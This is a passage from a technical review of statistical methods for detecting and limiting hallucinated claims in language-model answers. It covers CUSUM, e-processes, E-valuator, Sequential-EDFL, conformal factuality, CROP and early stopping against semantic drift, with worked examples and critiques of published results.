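CUSUM keeps starting new tests, so in text of unlimited length one of them eventually raises a false alarm. A single one-sided Wald test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and e-processes, which the next section covers, do so under weaker assumptions.

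### False passages end

Lorden's bound assumes that once the change happens, it lasts. In RAGTruth, a false token is followed by another false token with probability 0.907, so the average false passage has a length of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.907} \approx 11 \text{ tokens}$$

If passage lengths follow this pattern, the median is about seven tokens, which agrees with the six to eight that Snel and Oh found. The recurrent CUSUM's typical delay is 11 tokens, and the chance that a passage is still running by then is $0.907^{11} \approx 0.34$, so about two times in three the alarm would come after the false passage had ended. For the linear score, with its delay of 31 tokens, this would happen 95% of the time. A late alarm can still prompt a retraction, but it comes too late to hedge the claim, and erasing the claim would also delete the true text that follows it.

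Average delay is a poor measure when the change is this brief. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends using the probability of detection within a fixed interval instead. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) gives the best rule for a version of this goal in which an alarm succeeds only if it comes within the first $\xi$ observations after an onset, and there may be several separate false episodes.

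If only the first observation counts ($\xi = 1$), the best rule has no memory. It compares the latest likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold, as inspectors did in factories before CUSUM existed. For longer windows, the rule adds up the likelihood ratios for every onset that could have occurred within the last $\xi$ observations and ignores anything older. With $\xi = 2$, it uses

$$L_t + L_{t-1}L_t, \qquad L_t = e^{Z_t}$$

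where the first term stands for an onset at the current token and the second for an onset one token earlier. At "Medal" in the Lindqvist sentence, $L_t$ is about 6 and $L_{t-1}$ about 20, so the total is roughly 128, nearly all of it from the possibility that the error began at "Norrland". The best threshold varies with the recent scores, because strong evidence that is still inside the window makes waiting one more token more attractive.

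These results suggest using only the current token's score for entropy, which is informative mainly at the first token of a false passage, and scores from a window of several tokens for a probe. However, Tajer and Heydari proved their rule optimal assuming independent observations with known distributions, and token scores are not independent and their distributions are not known.

### Other limits of the change-point model

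Itkin defends the simple pattern of true and false tokens by showing that tokens before the previous one hardly matter. Including a second earlier token improves the fit by only 0.33%, and a third or fourth adds about as little. But annotators mark whole phrases as false, so some of the persistence in the labels comes from how people highlight text. The delay is also measured from the start of the highlighted phrase, which may come before the word that is wrong.

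The pattern fits less well across whole answers. If false passages began independently at a rate of 0.0044 per token, about 41% of 120-token answers would contain one. The share in the test set was 35%, which suggests that errors cluster in some answers, although variation in answer length could also contribute. The study covers only the first onset in each answer and does not address how a detector should reset after a false passage ends.

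A more basic limit is that RAGTruth's labels measure only whether an answer agrees with the supplied document. A true statement can count as false because the document never mentions it, and a faithful summary of a mistaken document counts as true. Several of the 33 features depend on comparing the answer with its source, which isn't possible when a model writes about Marta Lindqvist from memory. The 1.3-token floor and the 11.5-token delay would both need measuring again for that case.

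## Error guarantees that hold whenever the model stops

CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur. Other methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole answer, however long it runs and whenever it ends. This limit doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. A monitor can leave sound answers alone and still miss most errors, and a model can gather plenty of evidence before it stops and still be wrong. A guarantee that the claims the reader sees are true is separate and harder to get.

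### Checking again at every token

Suppose each token's score in true text is equally likely to be high or low, like a fair coin, and high scores are more common in false text. A standard test at the 5% level, applied once after 20 tokens, raises an alarm if at least 15 scores are high. In true text, the chance of an alarm is 2.1%.

A live monitor must be able to raise an alarm before token 20, so suppose it runs the corresponding 5% test after every token. It then raises an alarm at five high scores out of five, seven out of eight, nine out of eleven, and so on. Each test has a false-alarm chance below 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 tokens is 9.9%, and it keeps rising as the text gets longer. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who repeats a fixed-sample test for long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

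### Betting against true text

An e-process avoids this by measuring evidence as the capital of a gambler who bets that the text is false. The gambler starts with 1 and bets on each score before seeing it, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the text is true. Formally, an e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers $E_1, E_2, \dots$ such that, in true text,

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \le 1 \quad \text{for every stopping rule } \tau$$

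True text covers many subjects and styles, each with its own distribution of scores. The definition in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) requires the condition to hold for every distribution the hypothesis allows.

Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, then limits the chance that the capital ever gets large:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha$$

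To see why, suppose the gambler quits when the capital first reaches $1/\alpha$. The average capital on quitting is at most 1, so the capital can reach $1/\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes the result as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once.

If 80% of the coin-like scores in false text are high, a high score multiplies the capital by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and a low one by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. In true text the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the bet is fair. The multipliers are likelihood ratios, so the capital is the exponential of Wald's running sum. For a 5% limit, the threshold is $1/0.05 = 20$.

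| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | high | high | low | high | high | high | high | high | high | high |
| Capital | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 27.5 |

The alarm comes at the tenth token. The repeated 5% test would have raised it at the eighth, with seven high scores out of eight, but the later alarm comes from a test whose chance of a false alarm within 20 tokens is 2.6% instead of 9.9%, and stays below 5% at any length. The chance doesn't reach 5% because the capital jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, and because the text ends. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap and looks for lower thresholds that still keep the guarantee when the length has a known maximum.

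Like Wald's sum, the capital reacts slowly to a late error, because a typical run of 60 true tokens first shrinks it to about 0.0000015. Farran's monitor, built to detect changes in a forecasting model's calibration, deals with this by setting aside a share $1/(t(t+1))$ of the initial capital for a new bet starting at each observation $t$. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

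Late errors take more evidence to detect. A bet that starts at token 60 has 1/3,660 of the capital, so to reach 20 on its own it needs 11.2 nats of evidence, compared with 3.0 for a bet with all the capital. If answers never exceed 120 tokens, equal shares of 1/120 lower the requirement to 7.8 nats, about the threshold at which CUSUM would interrupt 5% of sound answers of that length.

### E-valuator

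Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied e-processes to systems that work in steps, such as an agent that calls tools or a model that solves a maths problem. A separate verifier scores each step. From the scores $S_1, \dots, S_t$ so far, the method computes

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \dots, S_t)}$$

where $p_1$ is the density of the score sequence for outputs that turn out correct and $p_0$ is the density for those that fail. When the output is going to be correct, $M_t$ is the capital from a fair bet. The densities describe whole sequences, so the scores may depend on one another in any way. When the output is going to fail, no other e-process grows faster on average (on a logarithmic scale).

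Nobody knows these densities, so a classifier estimates, after each step, the probability $g_t$ that the output will be correct. Bayes' rule turns this into a ratio:

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the overall share of correct outputs. If $\pi$ is 0.8 and $g_t$ has fallen to 0.2, the ratio is $4 \times 4 = 16$, just short of 20.

The estimated ratio may no longer be a fair bet, because its average can exceed 1 even when the hypothesis under test is true (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026, *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*). In the coin example, suppose the designer estimates that 45% of scores in true text are high, when the real figure is 50%. The multipliers become 1.78 and 0.36, which average 1.07. After 20 tokens the average capital is 3.9, and the limit on false alarms has risen from 5% to $3.9/20$, or about 20%.

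E-valuator therefore takes its threshold from data instead of using $1/\alpha$. On a second set of labelled outputs, it records the highest ratio that each correct output reached, and picks a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, with a margin for sampling error. The false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 correct examples. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

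This guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality, because an unlucky set of examples can break it and it covers only outputs that resemble the examples. The procedure would control false alarms with any other score too, but the ratio catches more failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failed outputs and 31% of correct ones. The same calibration applied to raw verifier scores flagged 36% of failures and 12% of correct outputs. A variant of Ville's threshold, applied to the estimated ratio, caught 84% of failures but flagged 41% of correct outputs, slightly over the limit. On maths problems, ending flagged attempts early saved 16% of tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

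A low false-alarm rate doesn't make the remaining outputs true. If half of all outputs are correct, E-valuator's HotpotQA rates let through about 34 correct outputs and 11 wrong ones per 100, so nearly a quarter of the unflagged outputs are wrong. Hegazy and colleagues limit this share directly, for systems that propose candidates until one passes a cheap check. They also repair the estimated ratio. If $\hat L$ is the estimated ratio for the new proposal (this time in favour of its being correct) and $\hat L_1, \dots, \hat L_m$ are the ratios for $m$ past proposals known to be wrong, they use

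$$E = (m+1)\,\frac{\hat L}{\hat L + \hat L_1 + \dots + \hat L_m}$$

If the new proposal is wrong too, its expected share of the total is $1/(m+1)$, so $E$ averages 1 no matter how poor the estimates are. The test case was protein design, where the system accepts or rejects each proposal as a whole.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares E-valuator with the much simpler method of a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score. The tests used maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by Mistral-7B, a much weaker model. E-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral at 5% and 10%, as expected when the ratio is estimated, while the calibrated version stayed within the limit. With the stricter of two calibration methods, the single threshold caught about as many failures as calibrated E-valuator and flagged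 them earlier, about halfway through the solution. The e-process may therefore not justify its extra complexity when calibration examples are available.

Both studies label each output as a success or a failure. A biography with forty true claims and one wrong date counts as a failure, and the alarm doesn't show which claim is wrong.

### Sequential-EDFL

Ending an answer once it contains enough is a separate goal. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, call their method for this Sequential-EDFL. It compares the model with a deliberately weakened version, the skeleton, which might be the same model without the retrieved documents or the worked examples. If the full model gives the drawn token probability $P$ and the skeleton gives it $S$, the token's information lift is

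$$X_t = \min\{\max\{\ln(P/S),\,0\},\,B\}$$

with $B$ a fixed cap. At $P = 0.8$ and $S = 0.2$, the lift is 1.39 nats. A token that the skeleton finds more likely counts as zero, so lift is never negative.

The method then updates a running product at every token:

$$M_t(\lambda) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \exp\Big(\lambda (X_s - \hat\mu_s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 \hat v_s\Big)$$

Here $\hat\mu_s$ and $\hat v_s$ are running estimates of the mean and variance of the lift, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. The method averages the product over 12 values of $\lambda$ and stops when the average reaches a threshold. For a permitted error rate of $\delta = 0.1$, the plain threshold would be 10. But the method restarts the product when the lift seems to drift and divides $\delta$ among the segments, so the threshold is 16.4 in the first segment and 411 in the fifth. In one example, about the population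 of the metropolitan area around Tesla's headquarters, the lift jumped as the model gave 2.3 million, and the answer ended at token 43 with the product at 17.8.

An optional gate delays stopping until a sentence ends and a quick check passes, such as running the arithmetic through a calculator. Because the gate can only delay a stop, it can't make the product more likely to cross the threshold. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 42.3% of answers that stopped mid-sentence were wrong, compared with 8.2% of those that stopped after a numerical expression.

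Across six benchmarks, the method used 22% to 28% fewer tokens than heuristic stopping rules and 19% to 23% fewer than a plain e-process. On three of them, the share of answers that had high lift but were wrong fell from 18.5% to 10.9% when the gate was added. Shihab and colleagues describe the 10.9% as the share of stopped answers that were still wrong. But accuracy with the gate is 83.4% in the same table, which would leave 16.6% wrong, so the 10.9% probably excludes wrong answers with low lift.

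The Sequential-EDFL paper states clearly that the guarantee doesn't cover truth. In one example, a model was asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles too much, and it answered that they get arthritis. The lift was high because the full model gave this myth a high probability and the skeleton did not, so the method ended the answer there. A simpler rule, which ran the checker at the end of every sentence and stopped when it passed, got 89.2% of GSM8K problems right, against 76.8% for Sequential-EDFL without the gate, but used 40% more tokens. The main experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, with a smaller test on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, all of which are far behind current models.

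### What the theorem covers

The main theorem says that, for any $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\text{stop at } \tau \text{ with } \sum_{s=1}^{\tau}(X_s - \mu_s) < \epsilon\Big) \le \delta$$

where $\mu_s$ is the expected lift at token $s$ given the text so far. "Sufficient" here means that the total lift has exceeded its own expected value by at least $\epsilon$. But the difference $X_s - \mu_s$ averages zero by definition, in finished and unfinished answers alike. Like the excess surprise in the previous section, it has no tendency to accumulate as the answer becomes more complete.

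The inequality also holds for every $\epsilon$, so it limits the probability that the method ever stops an answer. At $\delta = 0.1$, the method should stop at most 10% of answers. In the experiments it stopped nearly all of them, and only 1.4% to 2.4% timed out. The product the software computed therefore can't have been an e-process for the text it was monitoring.

The running estimates help explain why. For the bet to stay fair, $\hat\mu_s$ must be at least the true expected lift, unless the variance term makes up the difference. The software must also fix the estimate before it reads the token. The published algorithm starts $\hat\mu$ at zero, although lift is never negative. With a steady lift of 1 nat and the algorithm's smoothing rate of 0.1, the estimate falls short by a total of 9 nats while it catches up. At $\lambda = 0.3$, this shortfall multiplies the product by $e^{2.7} \approx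 15$ before the deduction for variance. The algorithm also breaks the second condition, because it updates $\hat\mu$ with the current token's lift before using the estimate. The main text correctly uses the previous token's estimate, but this would not correct the low starting value. The appendix's proofs that the gate and the restarts are safe assume the main theorem.

The experiments define "sufficient" differently. They count a stop as premature if the result at that point differs from the one the model would have reached by finishing, or if the sentence is incomplete. With the unadjusted variance estimate, the premature-stop rate was 0.124 on GSM8K and ranged from 0.112 to 0.147 across the six benchmarks, above the 0.10 target. Multiplying the variance estimate by 1.3 and an added safety margin by 1.5 brought the rate below 0.10 on every benchmark. An exact e-process for this kind of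 error would not have needed these factors. The rate stays under 0.10 because Shihab and colleagues tuned the method on similar questions, so a new kind of question may need new tuning.

In a sounder version, the tester could decide in advance what level of lift is too low and bet that the average lift is higher. A stop would then be real evidence of high lift. Someone would still have to show that answers with high lift are complete.

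### Filtering claims after the answer is complete

Conformal factuality aims at truth more directly. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed splitting a finished answer into claims, scoring each one, and deleting those below a threshold chosen on labelled answers. For each labelled answer $i$, let $V_i$ be the highest score of any false claim in it. With $n$ such answers and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these values, where

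$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 19 labelled answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score of any false claim in those answers. If we take the highest-scoring false claim from each of the 20 answers, including the new one, the new answer's claim is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first and exceeding the threshold. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) gives the formal condition that the labelled answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

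The method limits the chance that a filtered answer contains any false claim. This limit is an average over answers, and Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the error rate may be much higher for one subject or group of users. An empty answer also counts as free of errors. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested the method on models that search for documents before answering. At a 95% target, only 17% to 60% of answers still contained any claims after filtering. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, 17% did, and 89% of those were fully supported. The overall success rate was about 98% because the other 83% were blank and counted as successes. Part of the loss may come from calibrating on only 30 answers, since at this target a single convincing false claim in those 30 sets the threshold for every answer.

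Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested thresholds calibrated on labelled claims from a different model. When they applied a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims to Qwen3-4B's, the share of error-free answers fell below the target, most sharply on maths problems. The share also fell below the target when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Putting enough of these false claims into the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

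### Moving the threshold to a live answer

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, a method closer to live use. CROP scores the risk of each step in a finished solution and keeps everything before the first step whose score exceeds a threshold. With 199 labelled solutions and a 5% error limit, the threshold is the highest at which no more than nine of the kept beginnings contain an error, because $(1+9)/200 = 0.05$. The steps within a solution can depend on one another in any way, since only whole solutions need to be exchangeable.

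CROP works on completed text, but its rule can run during generation if each step's score uses only the text up to that step. A system would hold back each step until it is scored and end the answer at the first step that scores above the threshold. The system would keep the same opening steps as CROP would from the finished solution, so the 5% limit on errors would still apply.

Cheung and colleagues found that some scores with a higher AUC kept shorter beginnings of solutions, because one high score on an early, correct step causes everything after it to be discarded. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% of steps, compared with 77.9% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole solutions, though the confidence intervals overlap. The longest solutions and those to harder problems tended to contain errors more often than average.

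Deleting single claims also works during generation, provided that the model continues from its original text and only the reader gets the filtered version. If the system also removes claims from the prefix, or replaces them there with vaguer or hedged ones, the rest of the answer will differ from the calibration answers. The designer then has to recalibrate on new answers generated with those interventions in place.

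### When the alarm never stops

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how far a monitor of this kind can stray from its guarantee, using forecasts rather than text. Their monitor tracked five streams, including weather, electricity and traffic data, and decided when a small model that corrected the forecasts should adapt faster. It used an e-process that assumes exchangeable scores. With a 5% limit, about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised any alarm, but all 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each.

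Some of those alarms may have been right, since real data do change and Han and Qu don't claim that theirs were stable. They therefore ran two controls. In the first, they used artificial scores that were exchangeable, and at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm, so the code was not causing the alarms. In the second, they ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and all 60 runs raised alarms, 33 to 42 times each. The scores in this second control came from the correcting model, which was adapting to its own earlier errors, and that adaptation was enough to break the assumption.

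The response to the alarms did more harm than the alarms themselves. During a disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the correcting model in its fast-adapting mode, and its error at the peak was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew out of control. Han and Qu also tried detectors that guarantee only a minimum average time between false alarms, and these went off in all 135 runs too. The useful part of the system was a simple rule that limited the influence of outliers, and this rule had no guarantee.

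Token scores are unlikely to be exchangeable either, because neighbouring scores are closely correlated, as in Itkin's data, and the end of an answer differs from its beginning. A monitor that treats the tokens of one answer as exchangeable could well behave as Han and Qu's did. E-valuator and CROP avoid this assumption by calibrating on whole answers, but they are still vulnerable to feedback, because a hedge or retraction changes the scores that follow. Han and Qu recommend that anyone reporting such a guarantee also state how often the deployed system raises alarms on clean data. For a language model, this means running the monitor with interventions switched on, using questions like those users ask, and counting how many true answers it interrupts.

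## Ending the answer early

If the claims in an answer are mostly true up to some point and mostly false after it, ending the answer at that point removes many errors and few true claims. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how closely biographies follow this pattern, which they call semantic drift. Their definition also covers text that contradicts itself or goes off topic, and they label claims in such text false.

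### The drift score

To score a text, list its $N$ claims in order and set $s_i = 1$ if claim $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then try every place $k$ where the list could be split in two. For each split, average the share of true claims before it and the share of false claims after it. The drift score is the highest of these averages:

$$SD_m = \max_{m \le k \le N-m} \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} (1-s_i)\right)$$

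Each side of a split must contain at least $m$ claims, and the best split is called the drift point. A text scores 1 if all its true claims come before all its false ones.

Suppose a longer biography of Marta Lindqvist makes ten claims, which are in order true, true, true, false, true, true, false, false, false and true. Five of the nine possible splits are:

| Split after claim | Share true before | Share false after | Average |
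|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.786 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.750 | **0.792** |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.563 |

The drift score is 0.79. The drift point comes after the sixth claim, although the first false claim is the fourth. Ending the biography at the drift point keeps five of the six true claims and removes three of the four false ones.

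The score doesn't measure how much harm an error does, so the drift point isn't always the best place to stop. If a true claim adds one point and a false claim subtracts $c$ points, stopping after six claims scores 4 when $c = 1$ but only 1 when $c = 4$. Stopping after three claims scores 3 in both cases.

### How much of the score is chance

Spataru and colleagues had LLaMa2-70B, an open model from 2023, write biographies of 500 people, each up to 500 tokens. A chat version of the same model split them into claims, and an adapted FActScore pipeline checked each claim. The average drift score was 0.78, or 0.80 without the 41 biographies that were entirely true or entirely false. Spataru and colleagues call this very high because they expect a text with true and false claims mixed together to score about 0.5.

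If the claims are in random order, the expected score is above 0.5, because the score uses the best split, and among many splits one will usually score well by chance. Any single split does average 0.5. When a share $p$ of all claims is true, the expected share of true claims before the split is $p$, and the expected share of false claims after it is $1-p$. With only four claims, two true and two false, the average score over all six possible orders is 0.69.

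A longer text has the same problem if one claim can form a whole side of the split. Take a biography with 47 claims, 21 of them true, which is about the average here. If the first claim is true, splitting straight after it gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{26}{46}\right) \approx 0.78$$

whatever the order of the rest. Spataru and colleagues also scored eight other models, from Falcon-7B to GPT-4. The drift scores all fell between 0.76 and 0.79, even though precision ranged from 25% to 54%. Such similar scores would be surprising if they mainly measured how the models differ.

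Spataru and colleagues used a permutation test to account for this bias. For each biography that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, they shuffled the true and false labels 1,000 times and found the best split of each shuffled list. Luck raises the shuffled scores in the same way as the original, so the comparison is fair. The main text gives the average chance of a shuffled list scoring as high as the original as below 0.02, while the appendix gives it as below 0.02%, a hundred times smaller. Even the larger figure is good evidence of drift, because if every biography had been in random order, the average chance for the 40% with the most striking scores would have been about 0.2. Drift therefore seems to be real in roughly two out of five biographies, and the test doesn't cover the others.

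The drift also starts early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims, so at most the first four or five claims were reliable. Only 34 of the 500 biographies had ten true claims before the first false one.

### Rules for stopping

Nobody can find the drift point without knowing which claims are true. Spataru and colleagues call stopping there the oracle, and they compared it with two kinds of rule that a live system could use.

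The method that needs less computation uses the end token, which a model produces when it has finished. At each step, the software checks how highly the model ranks this token as the next one, and ends the answer as soon as it is among the top ten. Requiring it to be in the top five gives longer answers.

The other rule compares the original biography with three more that the model writes about the same person. For each original sentence, a similarity measure called BERTScore finds the closest sentence in each of the other three biographies. The original sentence's inconsistency is 1 minus its average similarity to those three matches. The answer ends just before the first sentence whose inconsistency is more than 50% higher than that of the opening sentence.

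The numbers of true and false claims in the table below are calculated from the length and precision that Spataru and colleagues report. The last two columns show scores, with 1 point added for each true claim and $c$ points subtracted for each false one.

| Rule | Claims per biography | Precision | True | False | Points at $c=1$ | Points at $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 | −4.8 | −77.8 |
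| End token in top five | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 | 2.3 | −15.9 |
| End token in top ten | 5.4 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Resampling | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 4.7 | −8.3 |
| Reranking, no early stopping | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 | 2.6 | −53.7 |
| Reranking and resampling | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | −11.0 |
| Oracle | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

At a similar length, resampling is clearly better than the end token, with precision almost ten points higher than the top-five rule's. It also takes about eight times as much computation as writing one full biography, whereas the end-token rules take less than a full biography would because they stop early. At $c = 4$, a claim has to be true at least 80% of the time to be worth making. Only the oracle gets above that, so all the practical rules score worse than writing nothing.

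For many of the people in the test, writing nothing was the best choice. In a variant that applied a fixed limit on inconsistency even to the first sentence, 272 of the 500 biographies were blank, and 88.7% of the claims in the rest were true. The people whose biographies had the most inconsistent opening sentences were mostly obscure.

Spataru and colleagues don't report what happens if every biography ends after 13 claims. Early claims are more reliable on average, so any rule that shortens the text will raise precision, and part of the gain from resampling probably comes from the shorter length alone.

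### Attempts to do better than stopping

Spataru and colleagues hoped to detect drift from the model's own uncertainty, which takes very little computation to measure. Across 4,516 sentences, token entropy had little correlation with accuracy, and averaging it over five samples of each sentence didn't help. Inconsistency had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy. But they averaged entropy over whole sentences, and Snel and Oh found that entropy is informative mainly at the first token of a false passage. An average over twenty tokens would therefore hide most of the signal.

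Reranking changes what the model writes instead of ending the answer early. The model drafts five versions of each sentence, and the software keeps the least inconsistent one that hasn't already appeared. Precision rose from 44.6% to 53.3% with only about four fewer claims, and the number of true claims went up. Combined with early stopping, reranking gave about 17 claims at 67% precision, compared with 13 claims for stopping alone. The full reranked biography took roughly 40 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

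They also tried to bring the model back to the facts by letting it query Atlas, a smaller model that searches documents for answers. With one question per biography, precision stayed at 44%. With unlimited questions it rose to 54%, but the biographies shrank to 19 claims and 54 of them contained no claims at all. The resampling rule reached 65% at about that length. LLaMa2-70B asked unnecessary questions, accepted wrong answers, and sometimes ended a biography with invented text about the question-answering tool. It had one example to learn from and no training in using tools, so the result doesn't apply to current models that have had such training.

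Continuing past the stopping point with reranked sentences didn't work well either. It added about two claims per biography and lowered precision by 1.7 points.

### Whether newer models drift

The best evidence on a stronger model comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose GPT-4o biographies lost four percentage points of precision between 100 and 500 words. On other subjects, such as viruses and scientific concepts, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. LLaMa2-70B declined far more, with precision falling by over half between its first few claims and the rest.

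Summaries show a similar pattern, although the errors here are statements that the source document doesn't support. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the document supported each one. For Llama-3.1-8B summarising Wikipedia texts of 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also became less faithful towards the end. Mistral-7B mostly did not, and at six of eight document lengths its last fifth scored at least as high as the average of its other fifths. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the way summaries are organised doesn't fully explain the models' decline.

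Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks that need no factual knowledge and have one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA strand. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest in this group of studies. Accuracy was again higher early in the output than late. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which compares outputs position by position. If a model skips one DNA letter, most of the letters after it count as wrong.

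In the DNA task, Amit and colleagues also changed letters the model had already written, then had it rewrite a later letter. The planted errors made the rewritten letter less likely to be right. Longer outputs also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that effect had appeared by the 67th letter. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem here, because half a matrix is of little use and the later errors come partly from earlier ones the model could have repaired.

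Some models from 2024 and 2025 thus still drift, but the amount varies a good deal, and GPT-4o drifts much less than LLaMa2-70B. None of these studies measured factual drift in a leading model from 2026.

### When stopping discards good material

Whether to stop depends on how reliable the rest of the answer would be, not on whether it would be less reliable than the opening. In LLaMa2-70B's biographies, the oracle cut an average of 34 claims per biography, of which about 11 were true. At 34% precision, those claims do more harm than good even at $c = 1$.

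GPT-4o is a different case. Suppose the number of claims is proportional to the number of words. If, in line with Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are 94.5% true and the whole is 90.5% true, then the remaining 400 words are

$$\frac{500 \times 0.905 - 100 \times 0.945}{400} \approx 89.5\%$$

true. At $c = 4$, each of those later claims is worth about 0.48 points on average, and a rule that stopped at 100 words because precision was falling would throw them all away. Stopping only begins to pay at about $c = 9$, where a claim needs a 90% chance of being true. (This treats a 100-word biography as if it were the start of a 500-word one, which is only roughly right.)

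The decline in reliability may also be temporary. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 words about a person's career after a section on their early life. Lengthening the earlier section from 100 words to about 400 lowered the precision of the career section only from 92.5% to 92.3%. A long text doesn't in itself make the next claim less reliable, and a model that has run out of facts about someone's childhood may still produce many accurate claims about their work. A one-step look-ahead rule would end the answer before it reached those claims. Stopping is right only when reliability has fallen below the payoff threshold and is likely to stay there.

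If the doubtful claims are scattered, leaving them out is better than ending the answer. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trains a model to do either, depending on the task. Before this training, the model answers each training question, and a larger model with access to the correct answer marks the errors. In biographies, where one fact rarely depends on another, the method deletes the false statements and keeps the rest. In maths, medicine and programming, later steps build on earlier ones, so the method replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". The model then trains on the edited answers.

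Training a Llama3-70B model in this way for the highest correctness raised its share of correct statements from 51% to 87% across the four areas, while its answers kept about half of their content. The method builds each training example from one of several attempts at a question, and developers can choose a milder trade-off by using the better attempts, which teaches the model to say more.

HALT also comes close to making the missing comparison with simple shortening. One of its baselines cut statements from the end of the training answers until they were as short as HALT's. This baseline balanced correctness and completeness less well than HALT, and on biographies and maths some of the models trained on these shortened answers gave less than 5% of the expected content.

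### Stopping a chain of reasoning

Much recent work on early stopping aims to save computation. Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, and these methods end the chain early. The reader still gets a complete answer, so stopping doesn't remove any claims. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that stopping makes the answer more accurate only if the model's current answer is more likely to be right than its final one would be. Predicting whether the final answer will be right is therefore not enough to decide when to stop. If two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers are 75% and 25% likely to be right, only the first should stop.

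Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a maths problem, and continued from each of them four times. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, mostly because of a handful of problems. A perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for that model and 2.5 for a larger one, while saving 39% of the tokens. Stopping early therefore mainly saves tokens, at least for short maths answers from small models. In the model-written biographies that Spataru and colleagues studied, by contrast, a perfect stopping rule raised precision by 37 points.

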